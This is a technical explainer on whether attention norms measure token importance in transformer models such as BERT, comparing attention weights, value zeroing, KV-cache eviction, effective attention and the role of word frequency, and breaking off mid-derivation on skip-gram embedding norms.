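# Whether attention norms indicate token importance in transformer models

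## Attention weights, value vectors and what a norm measures

An attention norm is the length of the vector that one word or word fragment adds to the representation of another inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind current large language models. Researchers use it to estimate how much the model draws on each word. An older and simpler estimate is the attention weight, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes for each pair of words. Kobayashi et al. (2020) proposed the norm in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* because the weight is only one of two factors that determine a word's contribution. It is harder to say whether the norm also identifies important words, because that depends on how importance is defined and on what happens to the other words when one is removed.

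### How a head builds its output

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens and usually adds a few special ones, such as a marker at the beginning of the text or a separator between two passages. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and then revises these vectors in a series of layers. A token's vector between two layers is called its hidden state.

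Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. BERT-base, the language model Kobayashi and colleagues used in their first experiments, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Attention moves information between tokens, which researchers call context mixing. The rest of the layer processes each token separately.

To update a token, a head computes a query vector from that token's hidden state. From every token that it can draw on, it computes a key vector and a value vector. (In a model that writes text from left to right, those are the current token and all the earlier ones.) The head then takes the dot product of the query q with each key k, divides by the square root of the key's dimension d′, and puts the results through a softmax, which exponentiates them and divides each by the total:

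α_j = exp(q·k_j / √d′) / Σ_m exp(q·k_m / √d′)

Here α_j is the attention weight of token j. The weights are all positive and sum to 1, so a head must assign a total weight of 1 even when no token in the text is relevant to the update.

Next the head multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds up the results and applies its output matrix W^O, which brings the sum back to the size of a hidden state. With x_j for the hidden state of token j, W^V for the value matrix and b^V for a constant vector (the value bias), the output is

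y = ( Σ_j α_j (x_j W^V + b^V) ) W^O

Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying every term first and adding afterwards. W^O can therefore move inside the sum:

y = Σ_j α_j f(x_j), where f(x) = (x W^V + b^V) W^O

This identity is exact. The head scales the transformed vector f(x) by α before it reaches the rest of the model. Queries and keys affect the output only through α, and the value and output matrices affect it only through f.

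The decomposition carries over to current language models with small changes. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) omits the biases and starts from hidden states that the layer has already normalised (rescaled to a standard size). In most open-weight models today, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen, a group of heads shares one key and one value vector per token (*PeekKV*, Go and Park, 2026). Each head still has its own block of the output matrix, and therefore its own f.

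The weight α_j depends on both the token that the head is updating and the token that it draws on, while the transformed vector f(x_j) depends only on token j's hidden state. In a left-to-right model, f(x_j) stays the same for every later token that draws on it, and only the weight changes.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Two 2019 papers reached different conclusions about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested mostly BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and then use a single attention step to pool it into one vector. They found that the weights agreed only weakly with two other measures of importance, the gradient (how sensitive the output is to a small change in a word) and leave-one-out (how much the output changes when the word is removed). On IMDB film reviews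 the rank correlations were about 0.44 and 0.34, where 1 means perfect agreement. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by at most 0.01, and often found them. In one negative review, the weight could shift from "waste" to "was" without changing the classification. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the replacement weights separately for each text, independently of the network that normally computes them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to make the same predictions with different weights. They found such models, though the weights were less extreme and worked poorly when used in a simpler classifier that sees one word at a time. On the film reviews, that classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy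 with a maximum of 1) was 0.700 with those weights, 0.905 with the original weights and 0.863 with equal weights on every word. They concluded that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation", and that its value depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which convinces a human reader, or a faithful one, which reflects what the model did.

Neither team tested a transformer, so their results give little direct evidence about one. Their dispute cast doubt on raw weights, and *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, lists the norm among techniques that address problems with them. Kobayashi and colleagues mention the dispute only as related work. They justify the norm by the formula above, since a ranking by α leaves out f(x). Their case therefore starts from algebra, unlike the two positions in the 2019 exchange, which *Attention Meets Post-hoc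 Interpretability* (2024) describes as resting mainly on experiments.

The algebra may still help explain Jain and Wallace's experiments. The pooled vector in their networks is also a weighted sum, and if the vectors in a weighted sum are nearly alike, reshuffling the weights barely changes the sum. A BiLSTM blends each word's vector with its neighbours before attention is applied, which plausibly makes the vectors more alike. Jain and Wallace's comparison of encoders fits this explanation, since the agreement between weights and leave-one-out was about 0.375 higher on average with an encoder that does no blending. They didn't measure the vectors, so the explanation remains a guess.

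### The attention norm

The attention norm of token j is ‖α_j f(x_j)‖. The bars stand for ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Since α is never negative, it can come outside the bars:

‖αf(x)‖ = α‖f(x)‖

The attention norm is the attention weight times the length of the transformed vector. If all transformed vectors in a head had the same length, the norm would rank tokens exactly as the weight does. In BERT the lengths vary, most visibly for the separator token, which receives large weights but has short vectors, and for frequent words, which have shorter vectors than rare ones.

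(Terminology note: "value norm" can mean the length of the value vector before the output matrix or the length of f(x) after it. The output matrix stretches some directions more than others, so these two lengths needn't rank tokens the same way. The length of the hidden state is another quantity again. Cunningham and Muça Cirone cite earlier findings that tokens with very large attention weights, typically the first in the text, combine an unusually long hidden state with a short value vector.)

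The definition so far covers one head. A layer adds up the outputs of all its heads, so token j contributes Σ_h α_j^h f^h(x_j) to the layer's output, where h runs over the heads. Kobayashi and colleagues use the length of this sum, ‖Σ_h α_j^h f^h(x_j)‖, rather than the sum of the separate lengths. If a layer has two heads that contribute (1, 0) and (−1, 0) for some token, the separate lengths add up to 2, but the token contributes nothing to the layer's output. Kobayashi and colleagues leave out the constant bias b^O that the layer adds at the end because it is the same for all tokens.

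Because the attention weights sum to 1, the value bias b^V adds the same vector, b^V W^O, to y however the head distributes its weights. An engineer could delete b^V, add b^V W^O to the output bias instead, and get a model with identical outputs for every text. But each f(x) would lose a constant vector, so the attention norms would change. The norm therefore depends partly on how the layer is written, as well as on what it computes. This problem doesn't arise in models without a value bias, but BERT has one, and Kobayashi and colleagues include it in f(x).

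### Four things that "important" can mean

The attention norm was designed to measure a token's share of a layer's output. By this measure, a token is important if the output vector y would be very different without that token's term in the sum. Kobayashi and colleagues argue that longer vectors contribute more to a sum, which is reasonable as a rule of thumb. But "share" is imprecise, because vectors that point in opposite directions cancel, so the lengths of the terms don't add up to the length of y. Cunningham and Muça Cirone's contribution weights account for this by giving each token a signed share, negative when its vector points against the output, so that the shares sum to 1.

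People who want to explain a model's behaviour usually care about effects on its prediction. Jain and Wallace's leave-one-out score measures such an effect. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes another, earlier test, in which Serrano and Smith (2019) removed tokens in order of supposed importance and counted how many they had to remove before the model changed its decision. They found that a ranking which combined each weight with its gradient predicted this better than the weight alone. A score is faithful if it predicts such effects well. The definition of the attention norm doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because the effect of y on the prediction also depends on the other heads, the rest of the layer and all the later layers. By the second layer, each hidden state already contains information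 from other tokens, so a long vector at some position may carry information from elsewhere in the text.

Linguistic informativeness is a property of the text and can be defined without a model. "Anaemia", for example, narrows down the subject of a sentence much more than "the" does. Word frequency is a common stand-in, with frequent words counted as less informative. A model may well favour informative words, and a heatmap of its scores will then look sensible to a human reader, which makes it plausible in Wiegreffe and Pinter's sense. The heatmap may still not be faithful, because a model can also rely on uninformative tokens such as commas.

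A model that generates text keeps the key and value vectors of earlier tokens in memory (the KV cache), and it may have to drop some of them permanently to save space. Engineers choosing which entries to drop need to know how much future tokens will draw on each one. *ForesightKV* (2026) uses this as its target, scoring each stored token by the attention it gets from future queries. Go and Park point out that the queries a model computes while reading a prompt differ from those it computes while writing the answer, so a choice based on the first set can discard entries that matter for the second. They add that even a score from the start of the answer can miss the one sentence in a long document that contains the relevant fact.

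A token can rank high on one of these and low on another. Much of the disagreement about norms comes from testing a score designed to measure a token's contribution to the layer's output against one of the other three.

### Two ways to take a token out

The obvious way to find out what a token contributes is to remove it and see what changes. Two common ways of removing a token inside an attention head give different results.

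Value zeroing sets the token's value vector to zero and leaves every attention weight as it was. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced the method as a measure of context mixing and evaluated it on encoder models, the family to which BERT belongs. Cunningham and Muça Cirone use the same kind of removal on current language models when they set a token's transformed vector to zero. If token k is the one to go, the head's output becomes

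y_zero = y − α_k f(x_k)

and the length of the change is ‖α_k f(x_k)‖, exactly the attention norm. For a whole layer, zeroing the token in every head changes the output by ‖Σ_h α_k^h f^h(x_k)‖. So for this kind of removal, at this point in the network, the norm is correct by construction. The guarantee ends at the layer's attention output. It covers neither the prediction nor the removal of the same token at several layers in turn, where each change alters what the next layer receives.

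Eviction takes the token out of the attention sum altogether, key included. This is what happens when a model drops an entry from its cache. The softmax now runs over fewer tokens, and the remaining weights have to sum to 1 again. Goel, Park and colleagues (2025), in *CAOTE*, work through the consequences. Write S for the denominator of the softmax. Without token k it shrinks to S − exp(q·k_k/√d′), which equals (1 − α_k)S. Every other weight therefore grows from α_j to α_j/(1 − α_k), and the new output is

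y_evict = (y − α_k f(x_k)) / (1 − α_k)

Subtracting y gives

y_evict − y = α_k/(1 − α_k) · (y − f(x_k))

so the length of the change is α_k/(1 − α_k) · ‖f(x_k) − y‖. Goel and colleagues prove this for value vectors before the output matrix. Go and Park carry it through the output matrix, and the form stays the same because the matrix acts on each term separately.

Eviction has the same effect as value zeroing, except that it also multiplies the resulting output by 1/(1 − α_k). This factor is about 1.01 for a token with a weight of 0.01, which hardly matters, but it is 10 for a token with a weight of 0.9.

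If f(x_k) is zero, the token contributes nothing, its attention norm is 0, and value zeroing has no effect. But evicting the token still changes the output by α_k/(1 − α_k) · ‖y‖, so the head's output doubles at a weight of 0.5 and grows tenfold at 0.9. The token had kept the output small by absorbing weight that would otherwise have gone to tokens that do contribute. Kobayashi and colleagues found roughly this pattern at BERT's separator and interpreted it as a no-op, in which a head leaves a token's representation almost unchanged.

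Conversely, if f(x_k) equals y, evicting the token changes nothing, however long its vector is and however large its weight below 1, because the remaining tokens have the same average. *MomentKV* (2026) makes this easier to see by splitting the eviction error into the attention that the evicted tokens held and the distance between their average and the average of the tokens that stay. For one token, the change is α_k · ‖f(x_k) − y_evict‖, which is another way of writing the same quantity.

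The attention norm is therefore a fair guide to eviction when α_k is small and y is short compared with f(x_k), because the factor is then close to α_k and the distance is close to ‖f(x_k)‖. Both conditions fail for a token that receives most of a head's attention weight and has a short vector, as special tokens often do.

### An example with four tokens

Suppose one head attends to four tokens, each with a two-entry transformed vector. A separator has a weight of 0.6 and the vector (−0.5, 0), word A has 0.2 and (3, 0), word B has 0.1 and (0, 4), and word C has 0.1 and (0, −4). Multiplying each vector by its weight gives (−0.3, 0), (0.6, 0), (0, 0.4) and (0, −0.4), which add up to y = (0.3, 0).

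| Token | Weight α | Value norm ‖f(x)‖ | Attention norm ‖αf(x)‖ (= change under value zeroing) | Change under eviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Word A | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.68 |
| Word B | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Word C | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.45 |

The separator ranks last by attention norm, yet evicting it changes the output most. Value zeroing moves the output from (0.3, 0) to (0.6, 0), a change of 0.3. With eviction, the weights of the three words rise to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the output becomes (1.5, 0), five times its original length. Of this total change of 1.2, the loss of the separator's own vector accounts for 0.3. The other 0.9 comes from word A, whose contribution grows from 0.6 to 1.5 because its weight rises when the separator is removed.

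The plain attention weights happen to give the right eviction order here, and a result in *ForesightKV* partly explains why. It proves that if no value vector exceeds a given length, the error from eviction is at most a fixed multiple of the weight that the evicted tokens held. A token with little weight is therefore safe to drop for the current query. But this is only an upper bound, and a heavily weighted token can still be evicted without error if its value vector equals y.

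Scores for single tokens also can't be added to get the score for a set. Evicting B alone or C alone changes the output by 0.45, but evicting both changes it by only 0.075 because their effects mostly cancel. *DropKV* (Zhang, Gurses and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula: the change from evicting a set of tokens is the sum of α_k(y − f(x_k)) over the set, divided by one minus the set's total weight. The vectors are summed before the length is taken, so opposite vectors cancel.

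The length of y also depends on the directions of the value vectors. Rotating C's vector from (0, −4) to (0, 4) leaves every weight and norm in the table unchanged, but y becomes (0.3, 0.8), nearly three times as long. *Error Certificates for KV-Cache Eviction via Randomized Design* (2026) uses such rotations to prove that a system that stores only the norms of its evicted value vectors can't determine the size of its error.

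The value bias also affects the norm in the example. If we add (0.5, 0) to every transformed vector and subtract it again in the layer's output bias, the model's outputs stay the same, but the separator's vector becomes (0, 0) and its attention norm drops from 0.3 to 0. The change under eviction is still 1.2, because it depends on the distance between f(x) and y, and both move by the same amount.

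This example covers only one head's output for one query. Suppose the later layers respond only to the second coordinate. Then removing word A, which has the largest attention norm, does not affect the prediction under either kind of removal, and neither does removing the separator. Removing B or C alone does change what those layers respond to. The weights also change with each query. If a later token gives C a weight of 0.7, C contributes a vector of length 2.8, seven times its present contribution. A cache that had kept only the two tokens with the largest eviction scores would no longer contain C.

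## Special tokens in BERT

BERT's tokenizer, released with the model in 2018, adds two kinds of special token. A classification token (CLS) opens every input, and a separator (SEP) closes each passage, so an input of two passages contains one CLS and two SEPs. In pre-training, BERT learned to predict masked words and to predict, from the final CLS vector, whether the second passage really followed the first. Neither special token stands for anything in the text, yet both receive a great deal of attention weight.

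### Where the attention weight goes

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran BERT-base on 1,000 random Wikipedia segments, each containing two consecutive paragraphs and at most 128 tokens. In layers 6 to 10, the two separators together received over half of all attention, compared with about 1/64 if attention had been spread evenly. The early layers put more weight on CLS, and the last layers put more on periods and commas. Clark and colleagues suggest that these tokens receive so much attention because CLS and the separators occur in every input and training never masks them, while periods and commas are the most common tokens after "the".

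The pattern persists after fine-tuning. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned the model on seven language-understanding tasks and found that, on all of them, earlier layers attend more to CLS and later layers attend more to the separator. After fine-tuning, some heads gave more weight to nouns, direct objects or negation words, but these weights were negligible compared with the weights on the special tokens.

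Clark and colleagues found that heads updating the separator give over 90% of their weight to the separators themselves. This is evidence against the idea that the separator collects a summary of its passage for other tokens to read, since those heads should then draw on the whole passage. In the tenth head of layer 8, direct objects give most of their weight to their verbs, and the most-attended word is the right verb 87% of the time. Words that aren't nouns mostly give their weight to the separator in the same head. Clark and colleagues therefore proposed the no-op hypothesis, that a head puts its weight on the separator when its function doesn't apply to the current token.

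"What Does BERT Look At?" measures how sensitive BERT's loss on masked words is to each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where the weight on the separator token becomes high, the sensitivity to that weight becomes very small. The paper concludes that increasing or decreasing attention to the separator barely changes the model's output.

That conclusion is a little stronger than the test supports. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output y. Since y is a weighted sum, the derivative of the loss with respect to one weight α_k is the dot product g·f(x_k). This derivative assumes that all other weights stay fixed, which a softmax doesn't allow. If a small amount of weight δ moves from the separator to word j, the loss changes by about δ g·(f(x_j) − f(x_sep)), which can be large even when g·f(x_sep) is zero. The experiment therefore shows that the separator's own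 vector has little effect on the prediction of masked words, but not that its weight could move to other words without affecting the loss.

### What the norms add

The dot product g·f(x_sep) could be small because the separator's transformed vector is short, or because the vector points in a direction that has little effect on the loss. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the lengths in uncased BERT-base, which has 144 heads, using 992 of Clark's Wikipedia sequences, which average 122 tokens.

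The standard deviation of ‖f(x)‖ within a head was 22% of the mean, averaged over all heads. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute most of this variation to the transformation f because the hidden states that enter a layer vary less (12%) and because, in the heads they examined, f stretches some directions at least 1.8 times as much as others. The 22% average is a poor guide to rare tokens, since even extreme norms add little to the spread when few tokens have them. If the two separators in a sequence of 125 tokens had vectors of length zero and all other vectors were equally long, the spread would be only 13%.

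Kobayashi and colleagues then summed the attention weights and the attention norms separately for four categories of token: CLS, separators, periods and commas, and all others. The first three categories received remarkably large shares of the weight, which reproduced Clark's result, but their contributions were generally small when measured by attention norm.

The category of other tokens has an advantage in such sums because it contains roughly 110 tokens per sequence, against two separators. The sum of the weights gives it the same advantage, though, so category size does not explain why the separators' share falls from one measure to the other. That fall is for the separators as a group, and each one can still contribute more than a typical word. When the separators hold half of the weight, each has about 60 times the weight of an average other token, so its vector would have to be about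 60 times shorter before it contributed less than that token.

The table gives the rank correlations between the attention weight α and the vector norm ‖f(x)‖. A correlation of −1 would mean that the norm always decreases as the weight increases.

| Token category | Pairs of α and ‖f(x)‖ | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CLS | 17,443,296 | −0.34 |
| Separator | 34,886,592 | −0.69 |
| Periods and commas | 182,838,528 | −0.25 |
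| Other tokens | 1,944,928,224 | −0.06 |

Kobayashi and colleagues call attention weights and transformed vector norms "highly inversely correlated" for [CLS], [SEP], and periods and commas, but this description fits [SEP] much better than the other two groups. The short vectors for periods and commas also agree with their finding that frequent words generally have shorter transformed vectors.

An attention head can produce a no-op by giving a large weight to a short vector. Suppose that every word in a text has a transformed vector of length 1, the separator has one of length 0.1, and a head gives the separator a weight of 0.9. The separator then contributes a vector of length 0.09. The words share the remaining 0.1 of the weight, so together they contribute at most 0.1. The head's output is therefore no longer than 0.19, whereas it could reach 1 if all the weight went to words. The layer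 adds this output to the token's existing hidden state, which hardly changes. The no-op requires both the large weight and the short vector. If the separator's weight were only 0.1, its attention norm would be even smaller (0.01), but the words would share the other 0.9 of the weight, and the output could reach a length of 0.91.

The negative correlation for the separator fits this mechanism, but it doesn't describe how a head adjusts to each word. Since f(x) doesn't depend on which token the head is updating, the correlation must come mainly from differences between heads, layers and texts. The separator tends to have a short vector where it gets a lot of weight. Kobayashi and colleagues show the same pattern in averages for each head. In almost all 144 heads, the separator has either a large weight and a short vector or a small weight and a long one.

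(A note on the table: an appendix to the paper describes the correlation differently. According to the appendix, it compares a token's weight, averaged over all the tokens that draw on it, with its average attention norm. The pair counts contradict this. The 992 sequences contain 121,134 tokens, and 144 times that number is exactly the count for CLS, so each pair belongs to an individual weight. Averages would give only 992 × 144 = 142,848 pairs. The average attention norm is also the average weight multiplied by ‖f(x)‖, so a correlation of −0.69 between the two would mean that the separator contributes less in absolute terms the more weight it gets. The main text's version, α against ‖f(x)‖, is more plausible. Kobayashi and colleagues have released their code, which should settle the matter.)

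### Effective attention

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, also corrected the weights for how the head transforms the vectors, but they started from the fact that different weights can produce the same output. A value vector in BERT-base has 64 entries, so in a text of more than 64 tokens, some combination of the transformed vectors, with coefficients that are not all zero, adds up to zero. Adding these coefficients to the attention weights doesn't change the head's output. With 66 or more tokens, one can also choose the coefficients so that the new weights are positive and sum to 1.

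If a is the row of attention weights and T is the matrix with one transformed vector per row, the output is aT. The row vectors u for which uT = 0 form the null space of T. Brunner and colleagues split a into a part in this null space and a part perpendicular to it. Only the second part, which they call effective attention, affects the output.

Equivalently, effective attention is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that still gives the same output. A long vector needs less weight than a short one for the same effect, so the method tends to shift weight from short vectors to long ones in similar directions. In the four-token example above, the raw weights were 0.6 for the separator, 0.2 for word A and 0.1 each for B and C. The effective weights are −0.016, 0.097, 0 and 0, and the output is still (0.3, 0). The separator's weight almost vanishes, as one would hope. B and C also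 drop to zero because their vectors cancel, even though removing either one alone would change the output. Effective weights can be negative and needn't sum to 1, as in this example.

Using effective attention on Clark's Wikipedia data removed both the separator's peak in the middle layers and the sharp peak for punctuation in the last layers. The weight on CLS also vanished in one passage that Brunner and colleagues examined closely, but they warned against generalising from a single example.

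Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, ran a larger test on five fine-tuning tasks. They sorted attention maps by visual pattern, using a classifier trained by Kovaleva and colleagues. One of these patterns is a vertical stripe, produced mostly by attention to special tokens. Switching from raw to effective attention reduced the share of maps with a stripe from 32% to 13% for paraphrase detection and from 36% to 14% for sentence similarity, but only from 18% to 15% for sentiment analysis. (Their raw-attention figures for the other two tasks, RTE and QNLI, are identical in four of five columns, which looks like a copying error.) The separator and punctuation lost weight in the final layer on most tasks. CLS received about as much effective attention as raw attention, contrary to Brunner's example and to the small norms Kobayashi and colleagues found.

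Differences between the models may explain part of this disagreement. Kobayashi and colleagues studied BERT after pre-training only, whereas Sun and Marasović trained it further on tasks that it solves from the CLS vector. Text length also complicates the comparison. Brunner and colleagues report that the inputs for paraphrase detection average 58 tokens, and below 64 tokens effective attention is normally identical to raw attention. Sun and Marasović state the length condition in terms of the maximum input length, which they set at 128, so they may have included the padding in short inputs. If so, the method could have moved weight onto positions that contain no text.

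The attention norm has no such threshold. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that it differs from the raw weight for both short and long texts. They add that it reflects how far f(x) shrinks a contribution, whereas effective attention only separates what cancels from what doesn't. However, norms ignore cancellation between tokens, which effective attention takes into account. The two methods agree on the separator, which is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on a limitation of one method. This isn't independent confirmation, since both use the same transformed vectors.

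Later work amended the definition. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts alternative weights only if the head itself could compute them, a condition that recalls Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection, which it calls efficient attention, whose weights are again positive and sum to 1.

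### Whether BERT could do without its separators

The no-op hypothesis implies that BERT needs the separators even though their norms are small. If a head uses the separator to avoid adding anything, it needs the separator whenever its function doesn't apply.

Value zeroing wouldn't reveal this need, because it changes almost nothing when the separator's vector is very short. Evicting the separators would reveal it, because their attention weight would pass to the other tokens. In layers 6 to 10, that weight averages over half of the total. In the head that links objects to verbs, all the words that aren't nouns would draw on other words in the sentence at full strength. Neither Clark nor Kobayashi tested eviction on BERT. Later language models have an attention sink at the first token, and researchers have trained some of them with another way for a head to do nothing, which allows a more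 direct test.

Even without eviction, a token that contributes little to one head's output may still be important. Kobayashi and colleagues' figures for each layer average the vector lengths from 12 separate heads, so they don't show whether the 12 vectors reinforce each other or cancel. Clark's gradients cover only the prediction of masked words. The separator may matter more for BERT's other pre-training task, next-sentence prediction, because it marks the border between the two passages. Brunner and colleagues expected CLS to draw mainly on the tokens around that border. The separator isn't the only cue, though, because BERT also adds a vector to each token that encodes which passage it belongs to. Kovaleva and colleagues state in passing that attention to special tokens is important for reasoning across sentences.

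CLS shows more clearly that a token with a small attention norm can still be important. A small norm for CLS means that it contributes little to other tokens, but CLS is the classifier's only input, so BERT's classification decisions depend on what CLS receives from those tokens. Clark and colleagues found that in the last layer, the attention from CLS is about as spread out as if it were divided evenly among 49 tokens.

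The same uncertainty affects studies that leave special tokens out. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of over 150 studies of BERT, reports that many analyses of attention look only at the weights between words. It argues that such analyses can't support conclusions about the model if the model's predictions depend on attention to special tokens. For example, BERT might store part of a sentence's syntactic structure in the vector of CLS. A search for complete syntax trees in the weights between words would then fail even though the model had the information. The survey mentions Kobayashi and colleagues' norms, which give special tokens less prominence, but still describes the functions of these tokens as poorly understood.

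Clark and colleagues ignored CLS and the separator when they identified each head's most-attended word, and report that this made little difference to the accuracy of most heads. Leaving out these tokens doesn't change how the other words rank, but rescaling the remaining weights can exaggerate the strength of a connection. Suppose a head gives 0.95 of its attention to the separators, 0.03 to a verb and 0.02 to everything else. If an analyst drops the separators and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, the verb's weight becomes 0.6, and a head that barely attends to the verb appears to attend to it strongly. The attention norm avoids this error because it keeps the verb's original weight of 0.03.

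## Frequent words in BERT

The tokens with short transformed vectors in BERT include some of the most common ones. Of about 30,000 entries in the model's vocabulary, the period ranks second by frequency, the comma third, the separator 28th and CLS 50th. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore suspected that BERT generally gives shorter vectors to frequent words because those words are less informative. Their experiment tested whether frequent words have shorter vectors, but not whether they matter less.

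### The correlation with frequency

Kobayashi and colleagues counted how often each vocabulary entry occurs in a reconstruction of BERT's training data, since the original isn't public, and ranked the entries from most to least common. For each token in the 992 Wikipedia sequences, they averaged ‖f(x)‖ over all 144 heads. They also averaged the attention weight the token received, over the heads and over all the tokens that attend to it. The table gives the rank correlations.

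| Tokens included | Frequency rank and ‖f(x)‖ | Frequency rank and α |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Without special tokens, periods and commas | 0.69 | 0.28 |

Rarer words have higher rank numbers, so the positive correlations mean that rarer words tend to have longer vectors. The correlation of 0.69 shows that this result doesn't depend on the separator and the punctuation marks, whose short vectors offset their large weights.

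Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that BERT reduces the information from frequent words "by adjusting ‖f(x)‖ and not α". The second row only partly supports this, because among ordinary words, rare ones also receive somewhat more attention weight (0.28). Including special tokens, periods and commas hides this tendency, because they make up roughly a tenth of the text and are frequent tokens with large weights. Among ordinary words, both factors of the attention norm tend to be larger for rare words, but the tendency is much stronger for vector length. Kobayashi and colleagues don't report a correlation for the attention norm itself.

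An average over 144 heads can also hide large differences between heads. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) describes one head in a left-to-right model whose attention weights correlate with token frequency at −0.97, so it attends to rarer words such as "Washington" and "offers". Nine other heads in the same layer attend more to punctuation and stop words (very common words such as "the"). *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) isolates a term that acts as a head's built-in bias toward certain tokens. This term correlates with frequency at −0.68 in one head and −0.31 in another. The effect of word frequency on f may also vary between heads.

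### Where the differences in length arise

Kobayashi and colleagues attribute most of the variation in ‖f(x)‖ to the transformation f, because the lengths of the hidden states vary only about half as much as ‖f(x)‖ does (12% against 22%). The 12% is an average over layers, with values from 6% in layer 7 to 23% in layer 12. It is probably low because BERT normalises the hidden states at the end of each layer. They also cite a factor of 1.8, which is the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values of f (the factors by which it stretches different directions) in randomly selected heads.

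The factor of 1.8 understates how much f can change a length. The value matrix turns a hidden state of 768 numbers into a value vector of 64, so at least 704 independent directions of the hidden state have no effect on f(x). Their singular values are zero, and the factor of 1.8 compares only the remaining directions. Suppose a head uses only the first of two coordinates and halves it. The hidden states (16, 12) and (12, 16) both have length 20, but their transformed vectors have lengths 8 and 6. Frequent words can therefore get shorter transformed vectors just because their hidden states point away from the directions the head uses.

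However, unequal singular values aren't evidence that BERT learned to do this, because an untrained head would have them too. If we fill two matrices of the same shapes as W^V and W^O with independent random numbers, random-matrix theory predicts that the largest non-zero singular value of their product will be a little over twice the smallest.

The evidence that f discounts frequent words is therefore the correlation of 0.75 and the fact that hidden states x vary less in length than f(x). This is suggestive, but Kobayashi and colleagues don't report how frequency correlates with ‖x‖, so part of the trend could already be present in the hidden states. Correlating frequency with ‖f(x)‖/‖x‖ would separate that part from the effect of f.

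The experiment also can't attribute the discount to W^V or W^O separately. For any invertible 64 × 64 matrix M, replacing W^V with W^V M, b^V with b^V M and W^O with M⁻¹W^O leaves f and all the model's outputs unchanged, because M and M⁻¹ cancel. But the value vector before W^O is applied changes from v to vM, which can have a very different length. The discount is a property of the two matrices together, and a researcher who measures the lengths of value vectors before W^O is applied may find a different relation between length and frequency.

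### Counting occurrences or vocabulary entries

Each occurrence of a word is a separate data point in the correlation. If "the" occurs 5,000 times in the Wikipedia text, it supplies 5,000 data points. The result therefore depends heavily on a small number of common words.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a share p of all occurrences belongs to common words and the rest to rarer words. Every common word has a shorter vector than every rarer word, but within each group, length has nothing to do with frequency. If we scale the ranks to run from 0 to 1, their variance is 1/12. The mean ranks of the two groups differ by 1/2 on both measures, which gives a covariance of p(1 − p)/4. Ignoring ties, the rank correlation is the ratio of the two:

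ρ = 3p(1 − p)

With p = 0.5 this is 0.75, exactly the value for BERT, and with p = 0.36 it is 0.69. So we can't tell from the coefficient whether vectors get steadily longer from common to rare words across the vocabulary, or whether BERT just treats a few hundred common words differently from all others.

Counting occurrences is reasonable for studying how BERT treats a typical passage. For a claim about words in general, one would first average the lengths for each vocabulary entry and then compute the correlation over entries. Another option is to split the vocabulary, as *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) does in a study of a different part of the transformer. It warns that frequent tokens can dominate aggregate results, so it forms three groups of tokens that each cover about a third of all occurrences and analyses each group separately. If BERT's vectors still got longer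 as tokens got rarer within the rarest group, a gap between common words and the rest couldn't fully explain the correlation.

### Whether frequent words are unimportant

Kobayashi and colleagues find their result consistent with the intuition that stop words are unlikely to matter much for BERT's pre-training tasks, because a word that occurs everywhere gives BERT little help in guessing a missing word or telling whether two passages belong together.

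This is plausible for the topic of a passage but less so for its grammar. A masked word that follows "the" is probably a noun or an adjective, and one that follows "to" is much more likely to be a verb. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) examines three properties that could make function words useful to a learner: their high frequency, their association with particular structures and their position at phrase boundaries. It measures how strongly attention heads link to function words using attention weights rather than norms, so it doesn't show whether these words have short vectors where a model relies on them.

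The intuition is weaker still for tasks other than pre-training. "Not" is one of the most common words in English, and removing it from "the film is not good" reverses the verdict. A rare surname in the same review probably has no effect on the verdict. With a correlation of 0.69, frequency rank accounts for just under half of the variance in length rank (0.69² ≈ 0.48). BERT may therefore give "not" an unusually long vector for such a common word, but Kobayashi and colleagues don't report lengths for individual words. Even a short vector could decide the prediction if later layers respond strongly to its direction.

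### Vector length and information

The evidence that length tracks information is better for an older type of model. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, studied skip-gram embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, trained to predict the words around it. They define a word's information gain as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of words that occur near it and the distribution of words in the whole corpus. KL divergence measures how far two probability distributions differ. "Dasyprocta", a genus of rodents, has an information gain of 10.27, while "the" has 0.04 because almost anything can occur near it.

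In the skip-gram model, the probability of finding word w′ near word w is proportional to q(w′) exp(u_w·v_w′), where u_w and v_w′ are learned vectors and q is a fixed distribution. Let u_0 be the vector that would reproduce the word frequencies of the whole corpus, and let G be the covariance matrix of the vectors v. For small differences, a standard approximation gives

2 KL(w) ≈ (u_w − u_0)ᵀ G (u_w − u_0)

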